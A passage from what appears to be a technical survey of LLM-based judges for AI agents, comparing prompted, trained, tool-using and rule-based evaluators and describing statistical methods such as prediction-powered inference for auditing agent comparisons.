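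With Claude Opus 4.8 as the judge, its ranking of all 25 configurations correlated at 0.94 with the ranking by reward. When two configurations' success rates differed by at least ten points, the judge rated the worse one higher in 0.9% of pairs. This error rate rose to 31% (27 of 87 pairs) when the difference was less than ten points, and to 45%, little better than chance, when it was less than five.

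Some of these disagreements come from error in the measured success rates rather than from the judge. Each strong agent's measured success rate has a standard error of three to four points, so the difference between two of them could easily be off by five points. In some close pairs, the agent with the lower reward may be the better one. The 31% is also uncertain, with plausible values ranging from 11.6% to 50.0%.

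Bodhwani and colleagues tried several ways to improve decisions on close pairs. Averaging four judges left the error at 31%. Refusing to rank two agents when the gap in their scores could be noise reduced it to 14.8% but left more than half of the close pairs unranked. In Li's data, combining judges helped when their biases pointed in opposite directions. On τ-bench, requiring three of four judges to accept a conversation cut the error of the retail comparison to 0.5 points. On the coding upgrades, where all three judges favoured the stronger agents, a majority vote still had a detectable unequal-error component in 11 of 20 pairs.

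Bodhwani and colleagues also report that judges favour agents from their own model family. Claude Opus 4.8 scored all agents higher than GPT-5.5 did, and the margin was 0.75 points larger for Claude agents than for the others. This comparison cannot show which judge is biased, because the same gap would appear if GPT-5.5 marked Claude agents down. Claude Opus 4.8 ranked three OpenAI agents highest, although an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest reward. This ranking is hard to reconcile with a simple preference for its own family.

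The question put to the judge mattered more than the judge's model family. A second judge, which saw the conversation but not the task or the tool calls, rated how satisfied a customer would feel. It gave 5.6 out of 7 to both an agent running on Qwen3-32B, which had succeeded on 37% of tasks, and one running on GPT-5.4, which had succeeded on 77%. The judge that saw the task and the tool calls gave the Qwen3-32B agent 2.5 and the GPT-5.4 agent 5.6.

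### Close agents with exact labels

Even a perfect judge would not settle every close comparison, because a benchmark has a limited number of tasks. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) notes that the two leading entries on SWE-bench Verified each solve 396 of the 500 issues. In *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?*, Huang (2026) compared all 45 pairs among the top ten entries, using test results rather than a judge. Huang gave each code repository equal weight and required a lead of at least two points that chance could not explain. The data did not establish a winner in 39 of the pairs, or in any pair when the uncertainty intervals were made wide enough to cover all 45 comparisons at once.

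The same analysis compares expert labels with a judge's verdicts on AgentRewardBench. The experts ranked the Claude 3.7 Sonnet agent first, with a success rate of 33.9% against 32.8% for the GPT-4o agent. A GPT-4o mini judge ranked the GPT-4o agent first. Because the experts' rates were so close, this reversal is weaker evidence of harm than Li's nine-point reversal.

Another of Huang's results seems to contradict Li's finding about borrowed corrections. Huang used expert labels for three of the web agents' runs to turn verdicts on the fourth agent's runs into probabilities of success. Whichever agent was the fourth, the probabilities had a lower Brier score than the raw verdicts. When Li transferred error rates between agents in the same data set, the average error of comparisons rose from 4.3 to 6.7 points.

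One study measures predictions about single runs, and the other compares agents. If 70% of the runs a judge accepts are successful, treating every acceptance as certain gives those runs a Brier score of 0.30, while assigning them a probability of 70% gives 0.21 (lower is better). Using a probability improves predictions about single runs even when it is somewhat wrong for the new agent. In a comparison of two agents, the same error shifts the estimated success rate of one of them, which can change which agent appears better if their rates are close. Huang also pooled labels from three agents and accounted for the benchmark each task came from, which probably made the correction more stable.

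### Auditing a comparison

Some monitoring tools check a judge by having it reassess a fixed set of labelled runs. This can reveal a change in the judge, but not errors it makes only on the new agent's runs, because the set contains none of those runs. Li recommends a paired audit, in which the developer picks a random sample of tasks, obtains reference labels for both agent versions' runs on each task, and uses the judge's verdicts on all tasks to make the comparison more precise.

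For each task, let *d* be the new version's reference label minus the old one's, so it is 1 if only the new version succeeded, −1 if only the old one did, and 0 otherwise. Let *z* be the same difference according to the judge. The estimate of the true difference is

D = mean of d (labelled tasks) + λ · [mean of z (all tasks) − mean of z (labelled tasks)]

Suppose the new version's success rate on 80 labelled tasks is 2.5 percentage points higher than the old version's, while the judge reports a gain of 10 points on those tasks and 6.4 on all 250. With λ = 0.2, the estimated gain is 2.5 + 0.2 × (6.4 − 10), or about 1.8 points. Any bias the judge has towards the new version affects both averages in the brackets, and it cancels on average because the labelled tasks are a random sample. The remaining difference suggests that the labelled tasks may have been slightly more favourable to the new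 version than the full set.

The method is called prediction-powered inference. The parameter λ sets the weight given to the judge's verdicts, from 0 (ignored) to 1 (full weight). A refinement called PPI++ uses the labelled data to choose the λ that makes the estimate most precise.

Li simulated audits of 80 tasks on the coding upgrades. The 95% interval was on average 14.9 points wide without the judge, 14.2 with PPI++ (about 5% narrower), and 19.8 with the judge at full weight (λ = 1). The PPI++ intervals contained the true difference 94.1% of the time, compared with 80.0% for intervals based on the judge alone. In audits of 20 tasks, the PPI++ intervals contained it only 89.5% of the time, because 20 labels are too few to choose λ well. On AgentRewardBench, PPI++ made the interval 13% narrower at 80 tasks.

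The saving is small because two versions of an agent mostly succeed and fail on the same tasks. Only the tasks on which they differ affect the comparison, and the judges were worse at telling success from failure on those. If ρ is the correlation between *d* and *z*, the judge's verdicts multiply the value of the labelled sample by up to

1 / (1 − ρ²)

The median correlation on the coding upgrades was 0.21, which makes 100 labelled tasks worth about 105. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) derives a general limit on such savings. According to its subtitle, a model judge "won't beat twice the data". The savings in the paper's experiments were even smaller than the theoretical limit.

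Li also calculated how many labels a typical comparison needs. Suppose two versions differ in outcome on 25% of tasks, one is five points better, and the developer wants an 80% chance of detecting this. On a benchmark of 300 tasks, the developer would need to label both versions' results on 217 tasks without a judge, or on 202 with a judge whose correlation is 0.46, the median on AgentRewardBench. Showing that the better version would also win on new tasks of the same kind would take 778 labelled tasks without the judge and 613 with it, both more than SWE-bench Verified contains. With a judge at the coding judges' correlation of 0.21, it would take about 740.

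## Prompted judges as a baseline for trained and tool-using judges

Anyone with access to a language model can set up a prompted judge in an afternoon, so researchers who propose a more elaborate evaluator usually use one as a baseline. Developers can then see whether the elaborate evaluator is worth the extra work. But the two evaluators often differ in several ways at once, and then developers can't tell from the scores which difference matters.

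In a fair comparison, the prompted judge and the new evaluator get the same information about the run. If only one of them can see the final database, the result mostly measures how much seeing it helps. Both should run on the same model or on models of similar ability, because any prompt can perform badly on a weak model. If researchers use labelled runs to choose the new evaluator's settings, they should use the same labels to adjust the prompted judge's prompt and acceptance threshold. They should also report the cost per verdict, since a developer who can afford an expensive evaluator could instead spend the money on a stronger model for the prompted judge.

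Extra input can explain much of a gain that seems to come from training. *Web-Shepherd* (Kim, Chae and colleagues, 2025) trained a model to rank five possible next actions for a web agent with the help of a checklist of subgoals. On tasks from WebArena, the trained model scored 97.8 out of 100, while a prompted GPT-4o mini scored 34.4 without the checklist and 60.0 with it. The checklist therefore accounts for about 40% of the gap between 34.4 and 97.8, and a frozen judge can use it too.

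### Web-Shepherd

Web-Shepherd, released in May 2025, is a process reward model, so it scores single steps instead of whole runs. Kim and colleagues argue that web agents need this because some actions are irreversible. A developer can sample eight solutions to a math problem and keep the best one, but an agent that tries to book a flight eight times may buy eight non-refundable tickets.

The model first turns the user's instruction into a checklist of *L* subgoals. For each proposed action, it writes feedback and then answers "Yes", "No" or "In Progress" for every subgoal. The score comes from the probabilities of these answers:

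r = (1/L) Σ [P(Yes) + 0.5 · P(In Progress)]

If the model is certain that one of four subgoals is complete, one is in progress and two are not started, the score is 1.5 / 4, or 0.375.

To get training data, Kim and colleagues had people demonstrate tasks on real websites, and GPT-4o wrote a checklist for each task. Several models then proposed other actions for each step. The researchers used a set of rules to remove proposals that might also be valid and kept the rest as wrong answers. They then fine-tuned small open-weight Qwen models on the resulting data, about 40,000 pairs of a right and a wrong action.

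In the test, the judge ranks a human demonstrator's action against four rejected ones. The score is the mean reciprocal rank, which is the average of 1 divided by the human action's position. The table shows this score as a percentage for judges that read the page as text.

| Judge | Checklist | Mean reciprocal rank, WebArena | Runs with every step ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | No | 34.4 | 5% |
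| GPT-4o mini | Yes | 60.0 | 15% |
| GPT-4o | No | 59.2 | 15% |
| GPT-4o | Yes | 69.7 | 15% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | Yes | 52.3 | 5% |
| Web-Shepherd, 3B | Yes | 91.1 | 60% |
| Web-Shepherd, 8B | Yes | 97.8 | 85% |

Ranking five actions at random would score (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5) / 5, or 45.7%. GPT-4o mini without the checklist scored lower, so it is a very weak baseline. A judge that gives several actions the same score can fall below chance if ties count against it, which may have happened here.

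The paper's introduction contrasts Web-Shepherd's 85% in the last column with GPT-4o mini's 5%, but GPT-4o mini reached 15% when it had the checklist and no screenshots. Every percentage in that column is a multiple of five, as it would be for 20 runs, so 85% probably means 17 runs.

The larger Web-Shepherd model leads even GPT-4o with the checklist by 28 points, so training clearly helped on this test. However, none of the prompted models was a reasoning model, and it is unknown how much a judge that reasons at length would narrow the lead. Web-Shepherd also trained on pairs much like those in the test, in which one action came from a person and the other from a model, so some of its advantage may come from recognizing how human demonstrators behave.

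Measuring how many tasks an agent completes avoids that problem. An agent running on GPT-4o mini completed 34.55% of the tasks in WebArena-lite, a smaller version of WebArena, when Web-Shepherd guided its search over possible actions. That was 10.9 percentage points more than with GPT-4o mini as the judge, at a tenth of the cost. The baseline is again the smaller OpenAI model, but cost is a good reason to choose it. Kim and colleagues estimate that a search with GPT-4o over all 812 WebArena tasks would cost about $14,000, or $17 per task.

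### Progress Advantage

Oh and colleagues introduced Progress Advantage, a method that needs no labelled runs, in June 2026. It compares a model that its developer has post-trained with reinforcement learning to the reference version from before that training. Post-training rewards good answers and penalizes the model for drifting too far from the reference version, so if post-training makes a token more likely, that token probably tended to lead to reward.

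Let *s* be the text so far, *a* the next token, π the post-trained model, π_ref the reference version and β the strength of the penalty. Let *Q*(*s*, *a*) be the total reward, minus penalties, that the model can expect after writing *a*. The best model under this kind of training has the form

π(a|s) = π_ref(a|s) · exp(Q(s, a)/β) / Z(s)

where *Z*(*s*) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives

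β log [π(a|s) / π_ref(a|s)] = Q(s, a) − β log Z(s)

The last term, β log *Z*(*s*), equals *V*(*s*), the value of the position before the model writes the token. The left side is therefore *Q* − *V*, which is called the token's advantage in reinforcement learning. With β = 1, a token whose probability rises from 0.2 to 0.6 has an advantage of log 3, or 1.10, and a token whose probability falls from 0.4 to 0.1 has an advantage of −1.39. The method combines these values into a score for each step, and the step scores into a score for the run, for example by taking the mean or the minimum.

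The derivation assumes that post-training found the best possible model, which is hard to check. The advantage also depends on the reward the developer used, which may differ from success on the task at hand. The method requires the weights of both versions, so it can't use closed models such as Claude, but it can score runs by other agents. Gemma4-4B predicted the success of two Qwen agents on airline tasks with AUROCs of 0.75 and 0.73.

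Oh and colleagues compared their method with trained reward models and with a prompted Claude Sonnet 4.6 on customer-service runs from τ²-bench. These averages over four agents are calculated from the published results.

| Method | Mean AUROC, airline | Mean AUROC, retail |
|---|---|---|
| Progress Advantage | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, prompted | 0.64 | 0.82 |
| ThinkPRM-14B | 0.52 | 0.59 |
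| WildReward-8B | 0.42 | 0.60 |

Progress Advantage can combine its token and step scores in 25 ways. For each agent's runs, the table reports the combination that did best on the evaluation labels, which is help the prompted judge did not have. When Oh and colleagues used one combination everywhere, Sonnet ranked first of eight methods and Progress Advantage second.

Sonnet's prompt could also be improved. It asks for the verdict first, then a confidence and a short justification, so the justification can't influence the verdict. The prompt tells the judge to fail runs that violate policy but has no separate place for the policy.

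The lead on airline tasks is also uncertain because there are few of them. For the Gemma agent, where the lead was largest, the 95% intervals were 0.72 to 0.97 for Progress Advantage and 0.44 to 0.78 for Sonnet. Oh and colleagues do not claim a statistically significant improvement in general.

Oh and colleagues also used Progress Advantage to choose one of eight attempts at each task. Across four benchmarks, the Gemma agent's chosen attempts succeeded 38.8% of the time, compared with 33.1% for an average attempt. For a Qwen agent, the figures were 62.1% and 54.7%. Progress Advantage beat the trained reward models, but the experiment left out the prompted judge, Sonnet, because of its cost, so it doesn't show whether Sonnet would have chosen better.

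### Tool-using judges

A judge with tools can gather evidence that is missing from the record. Zhuge and colleagues introduced this approach in *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2025) to evaluate agents that write code. According to *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026), the judge had tools to map a project's structure, find and read files, and search for and retrieve information. It also kept feedback on individual steps, so it could assess more than the final output.

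Shi and colleagues released AJ-Bench in April 2026 to cover more kinds of task, because they considered the early tests of such judges too small and too focused on code. Its 516 runs come from 155 tasks in web search, files and databases, and office documents. For all but the search tasks, a program repeats the agent's actions to recreate the environment as the agent left it. The judge can then open files, query the database or click through the document.

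For search tasks, the judge can use a browser. In one run, an agent listed *The Beekeeper* as a film that opened on the same day in China and the United States. A judge with only a prompt has to rely on what it learned in training for the release dates, but the tool-using judge opened a box-office page that gave 12 January 2024 for both countries.

The table shows F1 scores for two models with and without tools, and for the best of the judges without tools.

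| Tasks | Runs | GPT-5 mini, prompt only | GPT-5 mini, tools | DeepSeek-V3.2, prompt only | DeepSeek-V3.2, tools | Gemini 3 Pro, prompt only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad search | 27 | 60.8 | 65.9 | 63.7 | 72.5 | 72.7 |
| Deep search | 156 | 68.4 | 75.7 | 62.9 | 82.1 | 81.3 |
| Files | 129 | 60.4 | 67.5 | 60.3 | 72.6 | 75.7 |
| Databases | 100 | 65.5 | 67.3 | 66.3 | 72.7 | 73.2 |
| Slides | 42 | 45.1 | 76.3 | 58.4 | 83.1 | 76.1 |
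| Text documents | 24 | 48.4 | 72.2 | 69.8 | 78.6 | 72.1 |
| Spreadsheets | 38 | 64.4 | 81.9 | 70.1 | 79.7 | 74.3 |
| Mean | | 59.0 | 72.4 | 64.5 | 77.3 | 75.1 |

Tools improved both models in every row, by about 13 points on average. That average weights each row equally, so the three kinds of office task make up 43% of it, though they account for only 20% of the runs. Weighted by the number of runs, the average gain is 9.5 points for GPT-5 mini and 13.7 for DeepSeek.

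The large gains on office tasks may come mainly from the extra input the tool-using judge receives. In the published example, the user wants a picture moved to the right side of a slide. The record, a log of clicks and drags with screen coordinates, shows that the agent dragged the mouse from *x* = 325 to *x* = 700, but not where the picture ended up. The tool-using judge could read that in the accessibility tree, which put the picture at 364 before the drag and at 930 after it, on a slide with its centre at about 834. The main comparison has no baseline in which a program pastes the final tree into an ordinary prompt. Such a baseline would show how much the judge gains from exploring the document itself.

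F1 also makes the prompted GPT-5 mini look weaker than it is. The published error rates imply that half of the office runs succeeded, so accepting every run would give an F1 of 66.7, which is higher than this judge scored on any kind of office task. On slides, it missed two thirds of the successes but accepted only 14% of the failures. A judge this strict might improve with a different threshold or wording. Its balanced accuracy on slides still rose from 59.5% to 77.8% with tools. GPT-5 mini used low reasoning effort both with and without tools, and more effort might have helped the prompted version.

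On file and database tasks, tools mostly helped DeepSeek recognize successes. It missed only 9% of the successes on file tasks and 6% on database tasks, but it still accepted 49% and 57% of the failures. GPT-5 mini accepted 38% of the failures on file tasks and 35% on database tasks. A developer who uses such a judge to filter training data would keep many failed runs.

Shi and colleagues sorted DeepSeek's errors and found that only a minority came from failing to use a tool. Without extended reasoning, the judge misread what a tool returned in 40% to 67% of its errors, depending on the kind of task, and drew the wrong conclusion from correct evidence in 11% to 54%. In one run, an agent had to fix a neural network with a layer that expected 256 inputs instead of 512, but it changed an unrelated line. The judge read the whole file and focused on that line, but never checked the size of the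 faulty layer.

The software around the judge also affects its score. With ReAct, a framework that makes the judge write out its reasoning before each action, GPT-5 mini scored 51.1 on broad search, almost ten points below its score without tools. DeepSeek scored 95.2 on slides with the same framework. Because tool use costs substantially more, Shi and colleagues ran only two models with tools on the full benchmark.

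### Hard-coded verifiers

A program can inspect the final state without a language model. *OpenComputer* (Wei, Ma and colleagues, 2026) provides rule-based checkers, or "hard-coded verifiers", for 1,000 tasks in 33 desktop applications. The checkers read saved files, databases and other application data. Each task has 6.9 checks on average, and a run succeeds if it passes all of them.

Wei and colleagues had people label 120 runs to compare the checkers with a prompted judge. The checkers matched the human verdict on 113 runs and the judge matched it on 95, a difference too large to be explained by chance. The checkers also matched the human labels on 97.3% of individual criteria, while the judge matched them on 92.2%. Because one wrong criterion can change the verdict on a run, a gap of about five percentage points on criteria grew to fifteen on runs.

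Screenshots can hide the details that determine whether an agent completed these tasks. In a spreadsheet, an agent typed "alpha beta" into one cell when the task required the two words in adjacent cells. With thin grid lines, both results look nearly the same, but a checker can read each cell. In a terminal, an error message may have scrolled out of view before the screenshot, but a checker can still detect that the output file is missing.

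The judge in this comparison read the agent's reasoning and actions to find the steps most likely to contain evidence for each criterion, then looked at the screenshots from those steps and could request more. Wei and colleagues do not name the model they used, and the judge could not query the application data. The result therefore shows the advantage of reading that data, but does not show whether a model with the same access would do as well as the code.

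The checkers had also been repaired with the help of a language model. Wei and colleagues ran an agent on 450 simple tasks and compared the checkers' results with a model's judgments of the same runs. They found 76 cases where the checker was at fault and automatically repaired 68 of them. Before these repairs, the checkers agreed with people on 85.2% of the 120 labelled runs, only six points more than the judge.

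One repaired checker had rejected a correct run in darktable, a photo program. The agent had imported three pictures, tagged them and rated them as instructed. The checker looked for the tags in a database file where the current version of the program no longer stores them, so it marked four of the ten criteria as unmet. The model that reviewed the run marked all ten as met. Similar repairs might have recovered some of the 44% of successes that rule-based checkers missed on the web tasks in AgentRewardBench.

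The choice of tasks also favours the checkers. Wei and colleagues excluded 17 tasks with at least one requirement that code could not reliably test, such as whether an arrow in a diagram connects two particular boxes. They suggest using code to check the application data and a model to judge layout and appearance.

### When to use a frozen judge

Each alternative to a frozen judge needs something that a new project may not have. Web-Shepherd needed people to demonstrate tasks on real websites. The tool-using judges in AJ-Bench needed an environment that a program can recreate, which is rarely possible after an agent has placed an order on a live website. OpenComputer needed commands for reading each application's data, an average of 17.7 per application, although coding agents wrote them. A frozen judge needs only the record of the run and a definition of success, so it suits new kinds of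 task when there are no labelled runs and there is little time for engineering.

Judges trained in another field can do worse than a prompted judge. In the comparison by Oh and colleagues, WildReward was trained on conversations between users and chatbots, and ThinkPRM on mathematical reasoning. On average, both predicted the success of customer-service agents less well than the prompted Sonnet. Even training on similar tasks does not guarantee a large gain. AgentPRM, which was trained on 8,000 runs from the shopping benchmark WebShop, chose a successful attempt on 33 of 100 WebShop tasks, while an average attempt succeeded 31% of the time.

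If a frozen judge's errors would have serious consequences, the first thing to add is probably access to the final state. For a shop with an order database, for example, one query can confirm whether the agent placed the order, and the judge can assess the rest from the record.

Stronger models have closed part of the gap between judges without tools and judges with them. Without tools, Gemini 3 Pro had a higher mean F1 on AJ-Bench than GPT-5 mini with tools, and came within about two points of DeepSeek with tools. But newer models were not always better judges. Without tools, GPT-5.1 scored 53.5, lower than the older GPT-5 at 61.0. All of these models date from 2025, so the benchmark's results may understate what a prompted judge can do now.

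A stronger model can also make better use of tools, so the clearest evidence comes from testing the same model with and without them. Shi and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Flash this way and found that tools raised its F1 by 2.1 points on file tasks, 3.8 on broad search and 12.2 on slides. The record of a file task already contains the text that the agent wrote, whereas the log of a slide task may not show where a picture ended up. If that difference explains the pattern, better models will close the gap between prompted and tool-using judges on tasks like the file tasks, but leave much of it on tasks like the slide tasks. The pattern did not hold for every model, though. Claude Sonnet 4.5's F1 on file tasks fell from 69.8 to 62.7 when it had tools.
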